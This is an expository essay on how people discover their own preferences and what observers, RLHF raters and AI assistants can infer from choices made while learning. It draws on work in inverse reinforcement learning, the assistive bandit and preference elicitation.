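An agent that is only discovering its fixed preferences can also reverse its choices, as Delaney and colleagues found in the fruit game, so a single reversal is weak evidence that preferences are not fixed.

Both defences work only if the agent learned something between one answer and the next. The gamblers in Las Vegas learned nothing about the bets between choosing and pricing them. The participants in the noise experiment heard a single sound by itself, so they did not have to divide credit among several causes, and a social security number contains no information about noise. Confused attribution can explain valuations that drift over months of mixed experience, but not ones that change with the wording of a question.

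### When trying something changes the person

For some choices, trying an option may change the preferences that the trial was supposed to reveal. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues this in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, such as what a durian tastes like, and some change what people care about most. Paul focuses on experiences that do both, and her main example is having a child. Before Alice becomes a parent, she can't know what parenthood would be like for her, so she can't work out how good it would be by imagining it. If she has a child, she may come to judge her life by different values.

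Suppose that by her present values, Alice rates a childless life at 65 and life as a parent at 55, but that if she became a parent, she would rate parenthood at 80. If she has a child, she will say truthfully that she loves being a parent, and an observer may conclude that she had preferred it all along. But if she stays childless, she will go on rating her life at 65 and parenthood at 55, and no fact about her present values makes this a mistake. Because having a child would change her values, she could learn from it what she prefers afterward, but not whether she already preferred parenthood before.

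Paul concludes that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to find out who they would become. The main reply is that ordinary decision theory can handle these choices. Richard Pettigrew develops this reply at length in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he treats a person's future values as one more thing to be uncertain about. Alice can ask parents who resemble her and form probabilities from their answers, much as she could with soup. She then has to decide how to divide the weight between her present and later values. In a simple version of the example, parenthood scores higher if her present values get less than 60% of the weight, since 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 80 = 65.

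The reply works well against the claim that Alice can't choose rationally. It helps less in finding her true preference, because the answer depends on the weights and nothing in her experience determines them. It also assumes that 65 by one set of values means the same as 65 by another. Paul also objects that other parents' reports describe how people respond on average, and that relying on them means setting aside one's own point of view in a very personal decision.

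The argument does not affect the soup example, because few foods transform the people who eat them. It matters most for choices about careers, partners and children, which are also the choices agents are least able to try on a small scale.

### What the models need from a "true preference"

Many economists and philosophers would replace Alice's true preference with her *informed preference*, meaning what she would choose if she had experienced the options and understood them. She can have an informed preference even if her liking for celeriac would form only when she tasted it. If any ordinary first bowl would leave her with the same lasting preference for it over tomato, she still misses something by never ordering it, and her reasons for not trying it are unchanged. The result that a rational agent can stop learning too early therefore still holds, as long as there is a reliable answer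 to the question "what would she prefer after trying it?"

If the answer depends on the order in which she tries things, or on the first price she hears, she has several possible informed preferences. The result then holds only for comparisons on which those preferences agree. Ben, who never tries the fruit, gets 65 from bread. If the fruit would be worth between 67 and 73 to him, depending on the circumstances in which he first tried it, he loses at least 2 each time he chooses bread instead. If the range is 60 to 75, nobody can say whether he has missed anything.

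Kahneman came to a similar view of real people. In 2015 emails that Sugden published, Kahneman wrote that people often feel that one of their conflicting answers better expresses their "true self". For example, people who first said they would not replace a lost theatre ticket often changed their minds after considering the loss of the same amount in cash, but those who considered the lost cash first still said they would replace a lost ticket. On other problems, such as choosing between medical programmes described by lives saved or lives lost, people who noticed that they had contradicted themselves were at a loss, and neither answer seemed truer to them. These were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people have a true self to consult as often as Kahneman thought.

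On this view, people have true preferences about some things and not others, and how much they prefer one option to another is often less certain than which one they prefer. In one of the experiments by Ariely and colleagues, more than 95% of participants valued a cordless keyboard above a trackball, although their social security numbers strongly influenced what they would pay for either. Alice may have an undiscovered preference for celeriac soup over tomato, even if no experiment could establish that celeriac is worth 9 to her and tomato 5. But her decision whether to try it depends on how large those values are, because she has to weigh one worse lunch against the later gain. If she has no settled idea of how much a better lunch is worth, whether she ever discovers her preference may depend on the first figure that comes to mind.

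## What can be inferred from the choices of someone still learning

Suppose Ben's taste for the unfamiliar fruit is fixed, and the fruit is worth either 50 or 70 to him. An observer who wants to find out which, perhaps to decide what to recommend to him, can usually see what he buys but not how much he enjoys it. So the observer has to make an assumption about how Ben chooses.

### The noisily optimal model

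If the observer assumed that people always choose what is best for them, a single careless purchase could rule out the true values. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning therefore usually adopt the *noisily optimal model*, which assumes that a person knows their preferences and usually acts on them, with random slips. In one version, the person picks the best option except on a small fraction of occasions, when they pick at random. In another, which economists call the logit rule and AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality, costly slips are rarer than cheap ones:

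chance of choosing an option = e^(its value/s) ÷ (the sum of e^(value/s) over all the options)

The scale s sets how noisy the choices are. With a scale of 5, someone who knows that bread is worth 65 and the fruit is worth 70 buys the fruit 73% of the time. If the fruit is worth 50, they buy it 5% of the time.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a person whose choices are independent of each other and who picks the best option more often than any other. If this model is true, an observer can easily infer which option the person prefers by counting how often each is chosen. The probability that a worse option has been chosen more often than the best one shrinks exponentially as the number of choices grows.

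### Twenty refusals

Ben, whose discount factor is 0.85, buys bread instead every time he sees the fruit. Suppose the observer starts with even odds that Ben values the fruit at 50 or at 70, and applies the logit rule with a scale of 5. Someone who valued the fruit at 70 would refuse it 27% of the time, and someone who valued it at 50 would refuse it 95% of the time. Each refusal multiplies the odds that Ben values it at 70 by 0.27/0.95, or about 0.28. After 20 refusals, those odds have fallen by a factor of about 10¹¹.

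But Ben would have refused the fruit 20 times whichever value was true, because he has never tasted it. His refusals follow from his prior and his impatience.

The first refusal can still be informative if Ben guesses well. Suppose half of the fruits he comes across are worth 70 to him, and the chance he gives a fruit of being worth 70 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Suppose also that his guesses are well calibrated, so that 30% of the fruits he gives a 30% chance are in fact worth 70. With his discount factor, he refuses any fruit he gives less than about a 55% chance, so about 28% of the fruits he refuses are worth 70.

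| Refusals so far | Chance of 70 under the noisily optimal model | Chance of 70 for an observer who knows that Ben has not tried the fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 20 | 1 in 100 billion | 28% |

The two observers nearly agree after one refusal. The later refusals add no information, but they make the first observer more and more certain. The record doesn't look odd to that observer, because someone who really valued the fruit at 50 would have a 38% chance of refusing it 20 times in a row.

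If the observer knows Ben's discount factor, his refusals show that he believes the fruit has less than a 55% chance of being good. Otherwise, Ben could equally be a patient person with a discount factor of 0.99 who gives the fruit less than a 10% chance.

The model can also make the observer too optimistic about a good. Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9, tries the fruit the first time she sees it, finds that it is worth 50, and goes back to bread. Her purchase raises the observer's odds that the fruit is worth 70 by a factor of 15, and her return to bread lowers them by a factor of only 3.5. The observer ends up giving an 81% chance to 70, the wrong value. Someone who understood that she was experimenting would conclude from the same two choices that the fruit is worth 50 to her.

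These errors can take a long time to correct. Suppose the shop runs out of bread after Ben's 20 refusals, so he eats the fruit, finds that it is worth 70, and buys it whenever he can from then on. The observer who uses the noisily optimal model needs ten of these purchases before 70 looks more likely than 50. An observer who counted only the choices Ben made after tasting the fruit would need only one purchase.

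### Observers who allow for learning

Chan and colleagues gave an early formal statement of this difficulty, which they call the *inverse bandit* problem. A person faces a bandit problem and sees the reward from each choice, while an observer sees only the choices and has to infer how good the options are.

Chan and colleagues simulated a person choosing among four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise gave nothing. The observer began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then saw five choices. It was given either a correct description of how the simulated person learned or the noisily optimal model. Its score was the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the true probabilities after seeing the choices. The prior scores 0, so a negative score means that the observer would have done better to ignore the choices.

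| How the person chooses | Score with the correct model | Score with the noisily optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Stay after a reward, switch after a failure | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit (a noisy rule that favours uncertain options) | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Knows the values, with occasional random picks | – | 1.55 |

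The noisily optimal model did worse than the correct one for every learner. Chan and colleagues note that it left the observer worse informed than its prior when the learner followed the best average or used Thompson sampling. The scores in their table show that this was also true for the upper credible limit rule, which had the lowest score of all. If the logarithms are natural, a score of −0.23 means that the observer typically assigned about 20% less probability density to the true values after watching the learner than before.

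The scores with the correct model show that some learners' preferences are much easier to infer than others'. A person who stays after a reward and switches after a failure reveals the result of every trial except the last. This is a poor strategy because the person abandons good options after a single failure. Thompson sampling is a much better strategy, but its early choices are so random that the observer can infer almost nothing from five of them.

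Real people's preferences are likely to be harder to infer than those of any of these simulated agents, since nobody can give the observer a correct description of how people learn.

### What the person's experience limits

An observer who knows exactly how someone learns still cannot infer from their choices how much they would value things they haven't experienced. In the inverse bandit, the person's choices depend on the true values only through the rewards the person has received, so the choices cannot contain more information about the values than those rewards did.

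Chan and colleagues derive a minimum from this. Suppose that any of N options is equally likely to be the best, and the observer wants to name it with a chance of error of at most f. The choices must then carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 16 options and a 10% chance of error, this is 2.6 bits, and the person's own experience must contain at least as much. Ben has no experience of the fruit, so his choices can pass on his guess about it but nothing more.

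Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more encouraging results by assuming that the person eventually learns. For one result, they assume only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks to zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing that the person's most recent choice is the best option.

But it may learn nothing about how the other options compare. Suppose Alice orders celeriac soup every day from the start. She has no regret whether celeriac is far better than the other soups or all the soups are equally good. Any estimate of her values must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and seeing her order more celeriac won't improve it. This matters when the celeriac runs out, because the observer doesn't know whether she will mind what she gets instead.

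In the other version, the person follows the logit rule, and their estimated values converge on the true ones. The slips are useful here because their frequency shows how much the options differ in value. If Alice chooses celeriac on 73% of days and tomato on 27%, and her scale is 5, then celeriac is worth about 5 units more to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who calculates values from the frequencies in this way becomes accurate in the long run. If Alice's own total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as one over that square root.

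Neither version covers the lasting ignorance that Delaney and colleagues describe, because the guarantees apply to people whose estimates are still getting closer to the truth. If the fruit is worth 70, Ben's average regret never shrinks, because he never tries it and his estimate stays at 60.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) relaxes the standard assumption differently, by inferring rewards from agents that are still improving their behaviour step by step. Its algorithm never reduces the size of its updates, so it can follow a reward that changes over time. An observer using this algorithm might recover faster from Ben's 20 refusals, but it would treat his discovery as a change of taste.

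*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with a set of feasible reward functions instead of picking one. This suits Ben's case, since an observer who knows he has never tried the fruit should keep both 50 and 70 in the set.

### What the order of choices adds

A refusal means something different once Ben has tasted the fruit, so the observer needs to track what he has tried and when. Ferreira and Gravel illustrate this with a traveller who is new to Indian food and makes the same four choices in two different orders.

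| Meal | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paneer, from dahl, paneer and dosa | Paneer, from paneer and dosa |
| 2 | Dahl, from dahl and paneer | Dahl, from dahl and dosa |
| 3 | Paneer, from paneer and dosa | Paneer, from dahl, paneer and dosa |
| 4 | Dahl, from dahl and dosa | Dahl, from dahl and paneer |

In both orders, the traveller picks paneer over dahl once and dahl over paneer once. In order A, she makes these choices at the first two meals, before she has tried both dishes, so she may have been finding out what she likes. In order B, she has already eaten both dishes when she makes these choices, so discovery cannot explain the contradiction if one meal is enough to learn a taste. An observer who had the menus and choices but not the dates could not tell the two cases apart.

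Ferreira and Gravel's least demanding test compares a chosen dish only with others the person has already tried, and it allows any choice of a new dish, since it may be an experiment. Ben passes this test, and the observer who uses it draws no conclusion about the fruit.

A stricter test assumes that the person also starts with a ranking of the dishes she has not tried. Suppose the traveller eats paneer, then chooses it over untried dahl. Next she chooses dahl over untried dosa, and then the still untried dosa over paneer. She has never contradicted herself about two dishes she knows, so she passes the first test. But she fails the stricter one, because her choices form a cycle that no new experience of paneer or dosa explains.

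The tests also distinguish people who look ahead from people who don't. Suppose the untried dishes look equally good to the traveller and differ only in whether she can have them again. If she prefers a new dish that will be back on the menu to one that won't, she seems to value what a trial will teach her. If she prefers the one that won't be back, Ferreira and Gravel suggest that she may fear forming a craving.

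To use any of these tests, the observer has to know what the person had tried before the record began and how many trials she needs. Ferreira and Gravel assume she needs only one. They point out that if the observer may assume any number of trials, discovery can explain every possible record.

### How people reveal that they are unsure

An observer who knows nothing about Ben's history may still be able to tell from his behaviour that he is unsure. Cooke identifies two signs of this.

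An observer can infer from someone's choices that they want to keep their options open. Suppose Cooke's commuter is offered a bus pass that would commit her to the bus tomorrow. If she takes the bus today, she has no reason to refuse the pass, because she will learn nothing that could change her mind. If she tries Uber today, she may want to wait in case she loves it. If she avoids commitments only when she is about to try something new, an observer can infer that she expects to learn about her tastes.

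Someone who is still learning will also give up some expected value now to experiment. Suppose the observer can offer Ben breads of different known values. If Ben will never see the fruit again, he chooses it over any bread worth less than 60, his average estimate of the fruit's value. If the fruit will return in a quarter of periods, he chooses it over any bread worth less than about 64. Someone who was sure that the fruit was worth 60 would switch at 60 in both cases, so the gap between the two thresholds reveals Ben's uncertainty.

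Cooke proves that a person who is uncertain about an option always has such a gap, and that its lower end equals the value they expect from the option. But the observer may only see choices where the alternative's value lies outside the gap. Ordinary bread is worth 65, which is above Ben's gap, so he never experiments with the fruit in the shop and shows no sign of doubt.

The observer also can't collect all of these comparisons by watching Ben, because his uncertainty disappears as soon as he eats the fruit. It would have to ask him for his plans in advance or compare many people with similar beliefs. Cooke gives a medical example of such a comparison. A doctor sees two patients with the same symptoms of depression and expects only one to come back. If the doctor prescribes them different antidepressants, the doctor may be testing what suits the returning patient.

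The observer can learn more from what people would pay for a choice. Suppose a voucher lets Ben taste the fruit and then choose between a portion of it and a loaf of known value. The table shows how much the final choice is worth to him, and to someone who is sure that the fruit is worth 60.

| Value of the loaf | Worth to Ben | Worth to someone sure of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | 60 |
| 55 | 62.5 | 60 |
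| 60 | 65 | 60 |
| 65 | 67.5 | 65 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 |

Ben thinks the fruit is worth either 50 or 70. The voucher therefore starts to gain value when the loaf is worth more than 50, and from 70 upwards it is worth no more than the loaf. In between, each extra unit of value on the loaf adds half a unit to the voucher, because he sees a 50% chance that he will choose the loaf. Cooke proves that prices of this kind are enough to recover everything the person expects to learn, provided that the observer knows one option the person is sure is best and one the person is sure is worst.

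All of this is still information about Ben's beliefs. If he were sure the fruit was worth 50, he would pay nothing extra for the voucher and never experiment, so the observer could not tell that he was wrong.

### Asking people what they want

Asking Ben does not solve the problem either. If he answers honestly, he will say the fruit is worth 60 to him, which is only his estimate. Economists often elicit values with random prices, as Ariely and colleagues did in their noise experiment. This gives people a good reason to be honest, but it may not give them enough reason to find out what they like.

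The answers may still be useful in aggregate. Suppose the fruit is worth 70 to half the population and 50 to the other half, and nobody has tried it. Everyone says 60, which is the correct average. But a shopkeeper who wants to know how many customers would eventually pay 65 will conclude that none would, when in fact half would.

Even the average can be wrong if the same misleading evidence has influenced everyone. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) gives an example, retold here with soup. A new soup is worth 1 to half of the diners and 0 to the rest, and everyone gets a free spoonful. There is an even chance that the spoonful is representative and each diner learns their true taste. Otherwise, it is so salty that everybody likes it, whatever they would think of a bowl. The diners don't know which kind they had.

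Diners who like the spoonful should value the soup at 2/3, and those who dislike it should value it at 0. The average answer is about 1/3 if the spoonful was representative and 2/3 if it was salty. The true average value is 1/2 either way, so a researcher who knew what the diners knew before tasting would estimate this more accurately without the survey.

As a remedy, Camara and colleagues propose that, before people state their own values, they predict the average of everyone else's answers and the researcher pays them generously for accuracy. If people's tastes are related, someone who learns about their own taste also learns about the other answers, so the payment gives them a reason to find out what they like. With large enough rewards, people can end up learning until their remaining errors are almost unrelated, and unrelated errors cancel out in a large sample.

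This can fail if everybody expects everyone else to stay ignorant. The other answers then reflect only shared guesses, and trying the soup doesn't help anyone predict them. Camara and colleagues prove that even then, the estimated average is at least as good as the best guess without a survey. In the best case, it matches the true average. They apply the same idea to voting, where committee members bet on the margin before they vote.

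They also prove that no method can offer the same protection for many other statistics, including the number of people who would buy at a given price. If people's tastes are unrelated, Ben learns nothing about other people's answers by eating the fruit, so a bet on those answers gives him no reason to eat it, however large the reward. The positive results also require an unlimited budget, a very large sample, and participants who can all learn their own values at some finite cost. That last condition is much easier to imagine for soup than for a career.

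*Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning* (2026) considers a more direct approach. Bidders first report their private information. The auction rules then assign each bidder a way to learn what the object is worth to them, and the bidders report again. They must commit in advance to this process and to the outcome, even if they don't like what they learn. Similarly, a surveyor could give people the soup before asking them about it.

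### Ratings of AI answers

Developers rely heavily on stated preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare or score a language model's answers, and the developers train a second model to predict these judgments and use it to improve the first. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), this work commonly assumes that one answer has a fixed probability of beating another and treats disagreement between raters as noise. The available data usually include the question, the answers and the rater's choice, but not how sure the rater was.

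Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In one dataset, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a plain greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater probably had no real preference about the exchange, and that in another 14 the rater had made one up on the spot. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common such ratings are overall.

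In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another version of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors did not average out in the harm ratings. The less consistent raters scored requests as less harmful by about 13 points on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, and raters like this could produce part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve models trained on the ratings.

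Repeating a question can show that a rater has no settled view, but not that they have a preference they haven't discovered. Ghafouri and colleagues treat answers that are stable over time and across wordings as a sign of a genuine preference. Ben would pass this test because he would say 60 every time.

Whether raters are in Ben's position depends on what they are rating. Someone who rates a joke has already experienced what matters about it, as Alice has when she finishes a bowl of soup. Someone who rates advice about a career or an illness usually has to predict how well it will work for them. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting at the time instead of what helps them later. Those patients might rate the comforting answer just as highly the next day, before they had seen the results of the advice.

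## When an assistant can help someone discover what they want

An observer who only watches Ben can't find out whether he likes the fruit, because he never eats it. An assistant with some influence over his lunch might get him to try it. Chan and colleagues study this possibility in a model they call the *assistive bandit*, which adds a second player to the bandit problem.

### An assistant that can change the order

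Suppose Alice sends her lunch order through an assistant. Each day has three steps:

1. Alice asks for a dish, based on what she has eaten so far and how much she enjoyed it.
2. The assistant looks at all her requests and its own past orders, then orders either the dish she asked for or a different one.
3. Alice eats what arrives and learns how good it was. The assistant does not see how much she enjoyed it.

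The assistant aims to keep Alice's regret low. It can always do as well as she would alone by ordering exactly what she asks for. To do better, it has to infer from her next request how much she liked her last lunch.

The assistant's job would be easy if Alice knew her tastes and only occasionally asked for the wrong dish, because it could order whatever she had requested most often. Suppose she asks for celeriac soup on 73% of days and tomato on 27%, and celeriac is worth 5 units more to her. Chan and colleagues prove a bound under which this assistant would lose at most about 45 units in total, or nine wrong lunches, however long she lived. If Alice were still learning her tastes, no assistant could guarantee such a limit, because its total loss could keep growing with the logarithm of time even if it saw every reward.

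An assistant can still help a learner who explores too little. Proposition 2 covers a person who most often asks for the dish with the best average so far. The assistant orders every dish repeatedly on a fixed schedule, at longer and longer intervals, whatever she asks for. On all other days it orders the dish she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per lunch then approaches zero.

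Suppose the assistant orders fish on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on for the Alice who gave it up after one bad meal. She gets only 14 fish in 10,000 days, but the number keeps growing, so her average for fish eventually rises above the value of the sandwich and she starts asking for fish. The assistant may be slow to respond, because it also counts her old requests. If she asked for sandwiches for 100 days, she has to ask for fish for more than 100 days before it becomes her most requested meal.

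If the assistant only copies Alice's most frequent request, it can make her mistake permanent. Proposition 4 proves this for a myopic learner choosing between an option of known value and one of unknown value, such as the sandwich and the fish. If Alice's first fish is bad, she asks for a sandwich the next day, which leaves the two dishes tied at one request each. If the assistant breaks ties by following her latest request, it orders the sandwich, and neither of them ever chooses fish again. Counting requests works for someone who knows her tastes and occasionally slips, because the slips cancel out, but it can fail for a learner because her mistake keeps her from getting the evidence that would correct it.

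A poor learner can be easy to help. Suppose each meal is simply good or bad, and Alice asks for the same dish after a good meal and a random other dish after a bad one. Without help, she would keep eating inferior dishes a fixed fraction of the time. But the assistant can tell from each request whether the last meal was good, so it can use the best available bandit strategy as if it had tasted the food itself. According to Proposition 5, the pair can match the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit problem. Alice's requests don't have to be sensible, as long as they show whether the last meal was good. She could ask for one particular dish after every good meal and another after every bad one, or just give a thumbs up or down.

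Proposition 6 shows that the assistant's help is limited by how much Alice's requests reveal, with the same minimum number of bits required as in the inverse bandit. For regret to grow only logarithmically, the assistant's chance of ordering the wrong dish must shrink in proportion to one over the number of lunches. With 16 dishes, Alice's requests must then eventually carry about 3 bits of information about which is best. They can't unless she has eaten enough of each dish, so an assistant that orders its current best guess every day won't achieve logarithmic regret.

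### What the simulations found

Chan and colleagues tested these results only on simulated people. Each person chose among four options for 50 rounds, using one of the five learning strategies from the inverse bandit experiment. The researchers trained a neural network to assist people using each strategy and averaged the results over 100,000 games.

When the assistant had the correct model of the learner, its help reduced the regret of the four imperfect strategies. Learners who stay after a reward and switch after a failure gained most, with regret falling from about 7.3 to 3.5. This is close to the 3.2 of the Gittins index, the best unassisted strategy. Learners who used the Gittins index did slightly worse with help, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. Across several versions of the strategies, the learners whose first five choices revealed most about the best option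 also had the lowest regret with help.

The next table shows how much the assistant raised or lowered the reward when it was right or wrong about how the person learned. For scale, someone who always picked the best option would earn about 40.

| How the person learns | Correct model | A different learning model | Assumes the person knows the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −2.20 to −0.11 | −3.95 |
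| Stay after a reward, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −2.21 to +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −1.53 to +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | −1.19 to +2.51 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 to −0.28 | −1.50 |

The noisily optimal model did harm in every case but one. An assistant that allowed for learning could also do harm if it assumed the wrong kind of learning. The assistant that Chan and colleagues trained on the first strategy was the safest, because it helped all four imperfect learners. The one they trained on the Gittins index harmed everyone except the person who used the upper credible limit. Nobody has a correct description of how real people learn, so these errors matter at least as much as the gains.

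In another version, the assistant moves first in each round and either picks an option itself or lets the person choose. The trained assistants first tried all the options on the person's behalf, then let the person choose, and then settled on the option the person chose. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the options' values skipped the first stage.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who gives losses too much weight. The assistant could see what kind of outcome each choice produced, but not how much the person valued it. When the riskier option was better, the assistant's help raised the average return only from 82.0 to 84.1, which was not quite statistically significant, while an unbiased agent earned 100.4. When the safer option was better, help lowered the return from 161.4 to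 159.2, because the person's caution had been useful. The simulation also treats this caution as an error, but if the person really does mind losses that much, an assistant that removes the caution from their choices isn't helping.

An earlier paper, *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* by Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), had 52 people play games with six slot machines and 30 plays per game. When a program assisted, participants named a machine, saw the program's suggestion and then chose freely. Playing alone, they lost about 23 points compared with perfect play, and the two best programs lost 22 and 23.

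Participants who played with the first of these programs did better than people or the program alone. With the second, they lost about 6 points more than with the first, although the two programs were almost equally good by themselves. Participants switched to the suggested machine only about 4% of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions changed what they chose later. An assistant that judged its suggestions by how often people accepted them immediately would miss most of this effect. But the points were worth the same to everybody, so the participants were learning about the machines, not their own tastes.

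### When a trial is worth suggesting

The guarantee in Proposition 2 concerns the average loss over an endless life, but Ben cares less about lunches further in the future. With his discount factor of 0.85, trying the fruit would lose him 5 and gain him 3.5. An assistant that knows no more about the fruit than he does, and discounts his later lunches as he does, will get the same numbers. If it orders him the fruit anyway, it makes him worse off by about 1.5 on average. Half of the people in his position would thank it afterwards, but the other half would have eaten a fruit worth 15 less than bread.

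A suggestion is justified only if something differs from the calculation Ben has already made. The assistant may know more than he does. Suppose reports from people with similar tastes put the chance that he will like the fruit at 60%. Trying it then means giving up 3 to gain about 4.3. But if the assistant tells Ben this, he will order the fruit himself, so better information is usually a reason to inform him rather than overrule him.

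An assistant may also have useful information about something a person has already tried. Alice gave up fish after one bad meal, and the assistant may know that the freezer had broken down that day. If she has only ever eaten celeriac in mash, the assistant can point out that she has never tasted it alone.

The assistant needs some evidence before it assumes that Ben, like the players in the online fruit game, underrates what he hasn't tried.

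The assistant can also make the trial cheaper, perhaps by getting Ben half a portion or a discount worth more than 1.5 units. Or it can make knowing his taste more valuable by finding the fruit more often. If it can find the fruit in 40% of periods instead of 25%, Ben's gain from that knowledge rises to 5.7, and the trial becomes worthwhile even at full price.

Finally, Ben may explore less than he would think sensible. Suppose he gives later lunches a weight of 0.9 on reflection, but doesn't think about them when he is hungry. The London commuters who kept their new routes after the strike may have been like this. This Ben would gain about 0.6 on average from a trial. His refusal looks just like that of the truly impatient Ben, who would lose 1.5 from it. If the assistant had to decide for him, it should order the fruit only if it were at least 70% sure that he had merely failed to think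 ahead.

The assistant can avoid this gamble by suggesting the fruit and explaining why. If Ben is truly impatient, he declines and loses only a few seconds. If he has understood the reason and still says no, asking again the next day pressures him without adding any information.

### Assistants for people who know their goal

The assistive bandit is an unusual kind of *assistance game*, a model in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Usually, only the person knows at first what the reward depends on, an assumption that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states explicitly. The assistant therefore has a reason to watch the person and ask questions.

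Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a large assistance game in the block-building video game Minecraft. The assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. In simulations, it built about a quarter of the house and reduced the number of actions the simulated person needed from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation. But the participants already knew which house they were building, so only the assistant had to discover the goal.

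*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) is purely theoretical and allows the person's preference to change from round to round. The person always sees their current preference, while the assistant sees only the person's actions. The algorithms earn about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks to zero. Under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. However, the sequence of preferences must be fixed before the interaction starts, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits when preferences can respond to the interaction. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes what people want by what it offers them.

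### Language models and half-formed wishes

People often ask a language model for something before they know exactly what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for an essay in a "unique tone" but can't say which tone until they have read one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

To train models for such users, Kim and colleagues built a simulated user with a hidden tree of wishes that run from vague to specific. The simulated user might start by asking for a poem about an animal, though it would prefer one about a pet, and ideally a cat. It can't ask for a cat until the model mentions one, writes about one or shows enough near misses. The model earns a reward for each wish it uncovers, minus a penalty for very long answers.

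In creative writing, one small model scored 45% at uncovering users' wishes after this training, compared with 39% when it was only instructed to help users explore. In technical writing, another model did not improve. Kim and colleagues also gave 75 real people a writing task with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the untrained model with instructions to explore. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

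Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) point out in *Beyond expert users* that a question may not be the right kind of help. Shoppers can say how much they want to spend if asked, but they may need to see several necklines before they know which they like, or hear an explanation before they can choose between two fabrics. In a study of 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater, nobody could immediately state a preference on all ten features. When people asked for examples, they could then state a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% after an explanation.

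These percentages count any preference a participant wrote down, whether or not it predicted what they would enjoy wearing. The students in the noise experiment also named a price every time, but an arbitrary number influenced their answers.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models on 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper had a target item, which a real customer had bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 94% of cases when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but when it had to learn them in a conversation of up to five turns, the shopper ended up with the item in only 28% of cases. No model exceeded 56% in any category after a conversation. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current assistants, but the way the models failed is more informative. They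 asked plenty of questions, but they did not volunteer technical explanations, and they often described items only in terms the shopper had already used. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

How much a language model can help depends on what the person is trying to discover. A draft of a poem is itself a trial. The person can read it in a minute and find out whether they like it, so it is worth trying even if a pleasant surprise is unlikely. For clothes, food and careers, a model can improve the person's guess and suggest a small trial, but the person still has to carry it out. A picture of a sweater doesn't show how the wool feels, and a description of celeriac soup doesn't convey its taste.

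### Who decides on the trial

An assistant that brings Alice fish when she asked for a sandwich is paternalistic, even if she ends up better off. She may reasonably think that what she eats is her decision.

A person can agree in advance to let an assistant depart from her requests. If she tells it to surprise her once a month, never with offal, and to stop when she says so, it is following her plan when it surprises her. She should also be able to go back. A bad sandwich spoils only one lunch, but before an assistant suggests a year of training for a new career, it should check that she could return to something close to her old job.

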